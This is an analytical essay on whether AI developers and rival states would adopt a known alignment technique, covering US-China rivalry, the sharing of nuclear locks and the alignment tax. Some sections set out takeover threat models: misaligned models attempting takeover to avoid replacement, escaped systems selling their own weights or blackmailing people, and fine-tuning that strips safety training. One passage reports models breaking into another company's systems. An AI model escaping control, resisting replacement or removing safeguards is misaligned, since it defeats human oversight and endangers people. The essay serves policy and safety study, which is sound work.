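Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed either. Even if every signatory kept its word, Anthropic would still need other evidence about some competitors before the strongest of its commitments that depend on competitors' actions applied.

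## Rivalry between states and the sharing of safety techniques

A government can impose the same burden on every developer in its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival, but it cannot do this to developers in another country. How the United States and China see each other therefore partly determines whether rivals could share the burden of a known solution, and whether a law would ever require one.

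### The fear of falling behind another country

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Derek Thompson says he often hears that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. The same argument applies to any alignment technique that takes extra time or reduces performance.

Donald Trump has made versions of this argument. In September 2026 he said that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress, "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). By November he sounded more flexible, telling CBS that he didn't mind guardrails. But he did not want rules that would put America in "a deep second position" to China, where he said developers faced no such restrictions (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals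 openness to guardrails*). Ten days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

Trump's claim about the lead weakens his case against brakes, because a country that is far ahead can delay somewhat and stay ahead. If every American developer spent four months applying a known solution and no Chinese developer did, the average American lead would shrink from seven months to three. The same delay would have eliminated the lead when the gap was narrowest, and a nine-month delay like the one for InstructGPT would put American developers behind even if they started with the average lead.

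His claim that China has no restrictions is doubtful. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes China as relying on strict government control and regulation of AI. But those rules don't necessarily require anything like an alignment technique, so Chinese developers might still avoid the burden of using one.

The foreign threat may also matter less to companies than they suggest. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that Silicon Valley leaders often say China leaves them no choice, although the strongest pressure on them since ChatGPT seems to have come from each other. If she is right, a rule that covered only American developers would remove much of that pressure.

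Some people in China feel the same pressure. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that delaying his company's training would be pointless because other companies' models would develop anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

### Why a hostile state might still want the technique

A state that builds the most powerful AI and then loses control of it has gained nothing by being first. Each state therefore has a reason to want its own systems to obey it, even if it distrusts its rival and doesn't care about anyone else's safety. An alignment technique protects the state that uses it even if no other state does, whereas a limit on weapons requires a state to give up something useful in exchange for a rival doing the same.

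Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It says that no single country can manage such risks alone.

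According to jacquesthibs (2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Still, a government can reject a slowdown that it suspects would preserve an American lead and also want techniques that keep its own systems under control.

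A government might also believe it already has enough control. The Straits Times article on Chinese scepticism suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Officials who trusted that plan would see little reason to put resources into alignment. The plan depends on their noticing the problem in time, which a system that hides its aims would try to prevent.

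A government that fears losing control of its AI system might still reject a technique that prevents this if using it makes finishing first much less likely. Suppose two states are equally likely to finish first, and one of them cares only about finishing first with its system under control. Without the technique, it would lose control of a winning system 20 per cent of the time, so its chance of success is 40 per cent (0.5 × 0.8). If the technique removed that risk but cut its chance of finishing first to 30 per cent, it would do better without the technique, whereas a cut to 45 per cent would be worth accepting. As in the race models, the argument from loss of control is strongest when using the technique barely lowers a state's chance of finishing first.

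### Using a technique, requiring it and giving it away

A government could use an alignment technique in its own military and intelligence systems without requiring private developers to use it. It could also require the technique at home but refuse to share it abroad. The risk of losing control of AI gives governments some reason to use the technique, require it and share it, but they have different reasons to hesitate over each.

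*Use* of an alignment technique is the easiest to expect, since armed forces already want weapons that follow orders. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the leaders could reach it, and it suggests they would find it harder to agree on a technique that would put them at a disadvantage. Human involvement is also a different safeguard from alignment, since an officer who approves a strike may be relying on a misaligned system's account of the target.

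*Requiring* the technique would burden companies that a government wants to win. Trump's remarks in November are compatible with some safeguards but not "robust" ones, and a rule that delayed every new model by months would probably count as robust. The *Qiushi* essay calls for legal and technical systems that keep AI under human control, but also for each country to choose its own form of governance. China could therefore impose a strict rule on its own developers and still resist an international one.

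Trump has been most definite about whether to give the technique to a rival. Asked in September about working with China on AI, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." By definition, the method of a known solution is already available to every developer. A government's willingness to share matters before then because it could keep a technique secret and prevent it from becoming a known solution. It also matters afterwards because a published method may be hard to apply without software, advice or access to experienced engineers.

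Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will lose control of a powerful system, with disastrous results for both countries. Suppose also that sharing a safety technique would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. If the government considers the disaster five times as bad as falling behind, it should share the technique unless doing so raises its chance of falling behind by more than 45 percentage points (9 × 5). If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, the limit is 9 points. Both limits fall by half if the rival is only 50 per cent likely to use the technique.

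At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. In November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Either country could use an incident channel to warn the other that it had lost control of a system, but the channel would not pass on a technique for preventing that.

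### What the United States shared about nuclear locks

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for helping a rival to be safer. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting weapons in Europe with permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. It also had reason to want them on Soviet weapons, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

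*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States has shared nuclear safety technology. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly through a public speech by a Pentagon official in 1962. They revealed roughly what the locks did but kept the detailed designs secret. Soviet engineers could develop their own locks from the general idea, so the United States could encourage a safer Soviet arsenal while revealing little about its own.

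By contrast, the United States did not supply the locks, known as permissive action links, when Chinese weapons scientists took an interest in them in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007). The help included training, helicopters and detection equipment. The American government also considered providing the locks but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials feared that American technology inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

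Ding's explanation relies heavily on the technology's complexity. A country can pass on a simple safety device by describing it. More advanced locks are built into the warhead, so specialists from the two countries would have to work closely and share knowledge that is hard to write down. That requires much more trust and risks exposing how the weapons work.

An alignment technique that a research paper could fully explain would resemble the early locks. One country could publish it, and engineers in the other could build their own version without running any foreign code. If the technique worked only with months of advice from people who had used it on the strongest models, sharing it would be more like sharing the advanced locks. Those people would know a great deal about how their company trains its models, and a government trying to protect a lead would not want them to share that knowledge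 with a rival.

### When a safety technique adds capability

Unlike a nuclear lock on a bomb, an alignment technique may well make the system it controls more powerful. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models much better at following instructions. A technique that kept an AI agent to its instructions through a week-long task would make accidents less likely, but it would also make the agent better at breaking into a foreign power station if instructed to. Bessent has already said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

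Every developer would want to use a safety technique that improves performance, but a government has more reason to keep such a technique from rivals. Sharing one that reduces performance is safer, but a rival has less reason to accept it and may even suspect a trick. Thorbecke reports that before the September summit, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

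Governments could start by sharing the methods that add least to a rival's power. The *Qiushi* essay calls for countries to develop and openly share tools for identifying risks, tracing software vulnerabilities and detecting faked media. It cites a 2026 case in which a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries and poor information sharing delayed the response. Thorbecke wants each government to know enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. Shared tests could show China or the United States that its models were misaligned, but they wouldn't supply the means of aligning them, which is the part most likely to have commercial and military value.

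### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of American companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that covered testing models for serious threats and being open about what the models can do (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). Neither the Chinese nor the American promises show how thoroughly companies carried them out.

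Tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025 had less favourable results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre is part of the US government, which competes with China, and developers have since replaced all of these models. The tests also measured resistance to misuse, which is only loosely related to whether a model is trying to do what its developer intends.

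What a developer expects of future AI may affect whether it adopts a known alignment solution more than its present safeguards do. To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies seem increasingly to expect human-level AI but not yet to take superintelligence seriously. Some are nevertheless pursuing systems that improve themselves, including Zhipu, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A company that wants self-improving systems but doesn't expect them to far surpass people could easily underestimate its need for a technique designed for superintelligence.

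Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers have promoted such models partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and run them for defensive work. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone.

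Anyone who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out a separate filter such as Anthropic's classifiers. Safety training is part of the weights, but further training can change those too. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single graphics chip and less than $200 to train one of Meta's open-weight models to refuse only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Users can also weaken safety training unintentionally. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, training a model to reason better weakened its safety training.

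Alignment that goes deeper than refusals might last longer, because fewer people would want to remove it. People who strip out a model's refusals usually want it to do what they ask, so they would have reason to keep alignment that makes it do so reliably. The greater danger is probably that users would accidentally damage the alignment while making the model more capable. A Chinese developer could therefore fully apply a known solution before release and still be unable to ensure that the versions in use a month later were aligned.

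### A government customer that penalised limits

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use its position as a buyer against a developer. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. Early in the dispute, the Pentagon asked two major defence contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, which the news site Axios called a first step towards blacklisting Anthropic (*AI 157: Burn the Boats*).

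The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

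Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on what customers may do with Claude, not over whether Claude does what its developer intends. A perfectly aligned model could still guide an autonomous weapon or search through citizens' messages. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon would object to an alignment technique, which an army has obvious reasons to want.

The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A known alignment solution would make models follow their developer's intentions more reliably. A government that distrusts the developer might see this as a danger, much as Pakistani officials feared a kill switch in American locks. Such a government would probably prefer a version it could apply itself, with its own instructions in place of the company's.

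## Whether adoption by the leading developer is enough

If neither companies nor governments can get every developer to use a known solution, some may adopt it while others do not. Premise 5 is that partial adoption would not prevent a catastrophe. Optimists reply that it could if the developer with the most powerful systems is among the adopters.

### The arithmetic of holdouts

Suppose each developer without the technique, or *holdout*, has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that developers with the technique cause none. With n holdouts, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for two holdouts and 23 per cent for five. If the leading developer among those five adopted the technique, the risk would fall only to about 19 per cent.

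On these assumptions, adoption by the leading developer reduces risk no more than adoption by any other, and the world remains in danger if even one developer doesn't adopt the solution. Partial adoption would still help, because each adoption removes four or five percentage points of risk.

The danger also accumulates. If a single holdout has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has a 40 per cent chance of causing one within ten years. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* centres on the argument that aligning one powerful AI does not make people safe unless nobody ever builds a powerful unaligned one. A reader replied that even a single aligned system could help to detect and stop unaligned ones.

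The risks from different holdouts may not be independent, because developers that train their models in similar ways could all end up with the same fault. In the extreme case, either all their systems cause a catastrophe or none does, and the total risk is 5 per cent whether there are five holdouts or one. If four of the five then adopted the solution, the risk would not fall until the fifth did too.

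Holdouts may not be equally dangerous either, because a system well behind the leader's might be too weak to do catastrophic harm, but this mostly just delays the danger. A holdout whose system matched the best open-weight model of early December 2026 would reach the leader's present abilities in about three months. A weak system might also act early. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that a misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it soon could attempt a takeover despite poor odds, since waiting would mean certain defeat. Many such attempts would presumably fail, and the failures might persuade other holdouts to adopt.

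The calculation changes most if aligned systems can contain unaligned ones. Suppose the leader's systems could prevent 80 per cent of the catastrophes that holdouts would otherwise cause. The risk added by each holdout would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and four holdouts together would add 3.9 per cent. This would reduce the risk more than if three of the four adopted the solution and the fourth remained uncontained, which would leave an added risk of 5 per cent.

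### What a leader could do with its lead

Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI strategy, compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill them all. A cautious developer has to go slowly enough to avoid the mines, but fast enough that a careless rival doesn't end up with much stronger systems. Karnofsky hopes that even if some developers are careless, the cautious ones will together be powerful enough at any given time to contain them, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

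Aligned systems could find and repair security holes before an unaligned system exploited them, and compete with it for money and allies. They could demonstrate the danger to persuade doubtful rivals, and improve the alignment technique so that those rivals could adopt it more easily. They could also make agreements between developers easier to check. For example, two developers might let each other's AI systems inspect their projects for signs of danger if the systems passed on only the relevant information.

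Karnofsky himself is not confident that this would work. He would find the situation nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many developers might not make the extra effort. Containment also requires the leading developer to do much more than hold back its own models, and that is all Anthropic has promised to do when it is ahead.

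### Copying the strategies of unaligned systems

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to think that aligned systems could compete with unaligned ones. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

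Suppose people with aligned systems control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and have every group copy the AI's strategy. On average they would keep 99 per cent of the resources, and they could do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

A known solution matters here because people can copy an AI's strategy only if they have equally capable AI systems that will carry it out for them. An alignment tax weakens the argument by slowing the growth of these people's resources. If they start with 99 per cent of resources and the unaligned AI's resources grow 10,000-fold, a growth rate 10 per cent lower than the AI's reduces their share to 97.5 per cent, and a rate half as high reduces it to just under 50 per cent.

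Wei Dai objected that aligned systems might be unable to copy a subtle strategy if they have to respect the mistakes of the people they serve. A person who doesn't understand why a plan is good may refuse it, while an unaligned AI doesn't need anyone's permission. Christiano replied that people could ask their systems to acquire flexible influence and leave the people in control of it, without the people having to understand every step. He shared a related worry that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

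The strategy-stealing assumption also concerns shares of influence, but an AI with a small share may still be able to kill everyone. An AI that doesn't need air or food could threaten to release a deadly pathogen, and people would gain nothing by copying that strategy. The assumption therefore supports the claim that aligned systems would win a long economic contest more strongly than the claim that they would prevent a catastrophe.

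### A rogue system with something to sell

An unaligned system that escaped from a holdout developer would seem to start at a huge disadvantage. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, estimate that the developer would begin with 100 to 1,000,000 times the system's resources. They compare the system to a rogue employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years. With more ordinary annual returns of 10 per cent for the employee and 5 per cent for the fund, it would take almost 200 years.

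But the employee may also know the fund's trading strategies, which are worth far more than $100 million to a competitor. Similarly, an escaped AI could sell its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Xu and Shulman imagine a model that cost $1 trillion to train. They assume that a monopoly on it is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, that a second seller would halve total profits, and that the buyer would capture 10 to 50 per cent of the market. Those assumptions make the weights worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to the buyer. (Their own upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving.) A reader pointed out that competition between two sellers can reduce profits by much more than half, and Xu agreed that the effect was uncertain.

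The argument is less worrying if the leading developer has adopted a known solution. A rogue model from a trailing developer would have to compete with a better model already on sale, so buyers would have less reason to pay for it. It would be most valuable to buyers the leader refused to supply, such as a hostile government.

Other readers rejected the comparison of resources altogether. Donald Hobson argued that a clever system could steal or sabotage a richer opponent's assets, or send one well-made message that turned the opponent's weapons against it. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors, who used a few advantages to defeat far larger societies. These objections are strongest if the rogue system is much more intelligent than its opponents, and weaker if the leader has aligned systems that are at least as intelligent as the rogue one.

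### Why defence might fail

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that overlapping safeguards in cybersecurity, biology and physical infrastructure would help, but that defenders must hold every area where a defeat would be enough for a takeover. If defences in five such areas each had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding, there would be only a 77 per cent chance that all five held. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present and considers the overall balance uncertain.

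Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company's AI could protect its customers' computers but would have little right to enter anyone else's. A police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own country, and a military AI that acted abroad might start a war. An unaligned system, meanwhile, could break into computers, steal money and blackmail people. But *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* acknowledges that the defender might have public trust, more money and the help of the authorities.

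A leader may not have long to prepare these defences. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in late 2026, so neither had a lead it could use for this. Xu and Shulman quote an argument by Christiano that large leads are unlikely anyway. He reasons that if a system that could take over the world is worth what it costs, then six months earlier someone would have found it worth spending half as much on a system that only transformed the economy. On this argument, the leader would face rivals that already had powerful systems.

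The leader could also decline to adopt the technique. In the earlier example of two equal developers, if only one adopted it, the winner would be unaligned 90 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent with a much smaller alignment tax. The claim that adoption by the leader is enough therefore depends on a low tax, or on an adopter that starts far enough ahead to stay in front despite a high one.

Even a leader that adopts the technique could give rise to an unaligned system if it loses control of its model's weights. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that once a developer releases an AGI widely, or someone breaches the developer's security, the AGI's guardrails are effectively gone. Anyone who stole the leader's best model would immediately have a system as capable as the leader's, and could retrain it without the technique.

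### Forcing others to adopt

A leader could prevent anyone from building unaligned systems instead of defending against them indefinitely. Yudkowsky calls a single action that achieves this a *pivotal act*, and his toy example is an aligned superintelligence that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* considers a pivotal act one of three ways to stay safe, along with lasting regulation and defences that reliably beat attacks. It notes that the leading companies don't seem to be planning a pivotal act, and it favours regulation.

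*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a pivotal act would be "risky or bloody" if AI improves fairly gradually. The leader's system would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, because it couldn't do anything as neat as melting chips from a distance. This could fail or lead to nuclear war. The company would also be committing serious crimes, and its targets might include careful developers it had misjudged.

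The essay nevertheless predicts that the first groups with such systems will attempt a pivotal act, on the grounds that the alternative is worse. If many people control aligned systems that can improve themselves, one of them may order a surprise attack, and whoever attacks first probably wins. According to the essay, the world could survive for a while with a handful of such systems under a few governments, as it has with nine nuclear powers. Universal adoption wouldn't remove the danger of a surprise attack, since the attacking system would be doing exactly what its owner wanted. This danger also gives other states a reason to fear a leader with an aligned system, and so to keep racing.

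A leader can avoid much of this by helping its rivals instead of coercing them. It could offer engineers, software or computing power to developers that found the technique too expensive. That would do little to sway a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

### Christiano and Critch on misaligned competitors

In online discussions in 2020 and 2021, Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how much it would help to make alignment easier in a competitive world. Critch had argued that alignment research generally does little for humanity's survival. Christiano replied that this left out the research's main benefit. He argued that if alignment is easier, more of the systems that developers deploy will be aligned, and misaligned ones will have a smaller competitive advantage.

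Part of their disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch thought companies mostly wait until a system is reliable enough, so better alignment methods bring the release forward without making the released system much safer. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, and would use some of the improvement to make the system safer. Suppose a new method cuts the time needed to reach a company's usual standard from twelve months to eight. Critch would expect the company to release four months earlier at the same standard, while Christiano might expect it to release two months earlier at a higher standard.

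Critch also described a future in which companies hand their management to AI systems. At first, each board regularly checks that its system is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the companies down, so the boards gradually drop them, though each wishes all the others would keep theirs. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

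Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while leading the board members to their deaths is misaligned. An aligned system could invest and compete just as hard, then let people decide how to use the proceeds. He thought looking after people would cost very little. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 per cent of their income and he reinvested 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a fall of only about a third, which strengthens his point.

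Critch worried more about people failing to bargain with one another than about the cost of supporting them. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single AI would take over the world. Carl Shulman thought such a gradual loss of control would be very hard to bring about if governments had aligned advisers to warn them that it would kill them. He noted that the United States, its allies and China had a large part of the world's economy, so they could bear a heavy alignment tax and stay ahead of smaller actors. His argument would fail if AI let small firms or countries match them first.

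Critch accepted that companies would be less tempted to abandon alignment if it were easier, but he thought an additional researcher could do more good by working on cooperation. He and Christiano did not resolve the question about release dates. Christiano's argument seems stronger for a known solution, since a developer gains little by refusing to adopt a technique that works and is easy to use. Critch's objection matters more if developers can use part of the technique and stop once their products seem reliable enough.

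### How much adoption would be enough

If attack will beat defence, as some think, every developer capable of building a dangerous system has to adopt the solution. If each holdout independently adds a 5 per cent risk, a government willing to accept a total risk of 10 per cent could tolerate two holdouts but not three.

The optimistic case depends on aligned systems having enough computing power to contain unaligned ones. The strategy-stealing argument, in which aligned systems copy any strategy that unaligned systems could use, suggests that they need a majority. They need a larger share if defence is harder than attack. If it takes k units of aligned computing power to stop one unaligned unit, aligned systems need k/(k + 1) of the total. If alignment also reduces performance, the required share is higher still, because each aligned unit does less.

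| Aligned units needed for each unaligned unit | Share needed with no tax | With a 10% tax | With a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

If three developers had equal computing power and only one adopted the technique, aligned systems would have 33 per cent of the computing power, less than even the easiest case in the table requires. With two adopters, they would have 67 per cent. One adopter might still be enough if the unaligned systems acted separately, since it would face only one equal opponent at a time.

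*The Polarity Problem* considers a world with far less adoption, in which each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large number of systems coexist, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned. By the measure in the table, that tenth could protect people only if one unit of aligned computing power could hold off nine unaligned units.

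## Making safety cheap enough that agreement matters less

The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that researchers can make safety cheap. If a known solution has almost no alignment tax, premise 1 is false, and it matters much less whether rivals trust one another or governments pass laws. The reply has four steps:

1. More developers use a technique as its tax falls.
2. Research can lower the tax.
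3. The tax can stay low for systems capable enough to be dangerous.
4. Modest pressure, or a law that few companies would fight, can cover whatever tax remains.

Paul Christiano has built much of his research around this strategy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, he said he wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more willing to accept a safe system with very narrow abilities. Christiano didn't insist on an alignment tax of zero. If no method could align every system perfectly, he would want to know how large the gap would be.

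### Whether a lower tax brings wider use

In a 2021 essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes compared the alignment tax to ordinary taxes. Governments enforce taxes of every size, but more people comply with a tax of 0.1 per cent than with one of 80 per cent. Avoiding a tax can bring lawyers' fees, bad publicity and the risk of prison, and people won't accept those to escape a small tax.

In a reply to the essay, Koen Holtman said Byrnes put too much weight on the size of the tax. He argued that selfish companies will complain about any rule, so it matters more whether others can detect violations. Byrnes agreed that a technique should be easy to check but saw this as separate from having a low tax. A technique with a 1 per cent tax whose use no auditor can detect might therefore spread less widely than one with a 5 per cent tax whose use anyone can verify.

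Developers sometimes accept a noticeable tax. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and added monitoring to its riskiest work. The monitoring raised that work's computing costs by about a fifth, and OpenAI promised not to pass the increase on to customers. But OpenAI did this after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would accept before anything went wrong.

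### Alignment that improves the product

The alignment tax is negative if alignment makes a model more useful. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike points out that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow. He thought most of OpenAI's customers would prefer the aligned model even if the company spent much more computation running the raw one.

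Companies would adopt a technique like that without being persuaded. But the comparison measured only what people notice in an answer, and excluded content restrictions, which may have their own alignment tax.

Safety work that improves products can also speed up the race. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In most of the cases tested, there is little downside to committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how good the safety technology will be. The downside is larger if the safety work also advances capability.

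### The trade-offs that remain

Byrnes doubts that the alignment tax can disappear completely. He argues that every powerful AI will have something like a dial, with greater safety at one end and greater capability at the other. Testing takes staff and computers that could be training the next model. A system can do less if it has no internet access or money, or if it respects every law and custom. A system that waits for people to understand its plans acts more slowly.

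Suppose an AI agent takes one minute per action and a person takes ten minutes to approve one. If the agent asks permission for one action in 100, its work takes 10 per cent longer. If it asks for one in ten, the work takes twice as long. For a later agent that works ten times as fast, asking about just one action in 100 would double the time, because each approval would still take ten minutes. The same amount of human supervision therefore causes a proportionally longer delay as systems speed up.

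A known solution could offset this growth. A system that reliably does what its developer intends needs less supervision, so the developer can make it more capable without taking more risk. Byrnes's point is compatible with a low tax, and he doesn't think a trade-off should disqualify a proposal. He would reject one only if it capped the abilities of safe systems at a level too low for superhuman safety research, and no extra time or money could raise that cap.

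### Paying the tax only where it matters

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes that developers use very expensive, heavily vetted agents for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe, and ordinary agents for everything else. If one task in 1,000 is critical and costs 100 times the usual amount, the total bill rises by about 10 per cent (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099). But if one task in 100 is critical, the bill almost doubles.

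Companies already limit bank account access to a few trusted employees, and the essay suggests handling frontier model development similarly. Anthropic similarly limits human review when it monitors its own AI agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious.

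The saving depends on sorting the tasks correctly. A misaligned system could do damage in work the developer had classed as harmless, or spread the damage over many small steps. The approach also suits safeguards that run alongside a model better than it suits new training methods. If alignment makes the model itself less capable, that loss affects every use of the model, unless the developer keeps a separate model for critical work.

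### The tax at dangerous levels of capability

A low tax on today's models may not last. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as varying with a technology's power. At each level of power, the tax is the amount people must have invested in safety to avert the danger, as a proportion of what they have invested in capability. A 10 per cent tax means ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability. This measure is closer to Leike's development tax than to a loss of performance.

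Some problems need solving only once. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security, by contrast, needs continual investment because each advance in computing opens new routes for attack. Many problems combine the two, requiring a large effort to find a solution and then a small permanent cost to apply it.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then fall. Weak technology needs little safety work, and once a technology is mature, the research into making it safe is done and only the running costs remain. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most to whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax settles.

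For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak where systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would find it hard to build up independent power, or to hide inside a company that was looking for them. By the time systems are far beyond human ability, researchers will probably have learned to build minds that think safely by design. In between, AI may automate capability research much faster than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure. He isn't very confident in this picture, and the last part depends on AI becoming good at questions that nobody can settle by experiment.

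If he is right, the peak matters much more than the present level. Suppose safety requires 2 cents for every dollar spent on capability today, 60 cents at the peak and 5 cents in the long run. A developer that always spends 10 cents would spend more than enough today and in the long run, but only a sixth of what safety requires at the peak. Measurements on today's models can't reveal this shortfall.

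Developers could prepare by doing safety research early, since Cotton-Barratt counts total investment, including work already done. But researchers may be unable to start some of it until systems reach a certain level of capability, and some may take time regardless of funding. AI might also help companies and governments coordinate, which would make a high safety tax easier to bear if the help came before the tax peaked.

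### Using AI to do the alignment research

The reply to the pessimists therefore depends on whether safety research can keep up with capability research. Leike proposes having AI systems do much of the safety research. These systems don't compete for customers, so a developer could tolerate even the 1,000 per cent performance tax in his earlier example, where it brought alignment research to 11 per cent of a new model's development cost.

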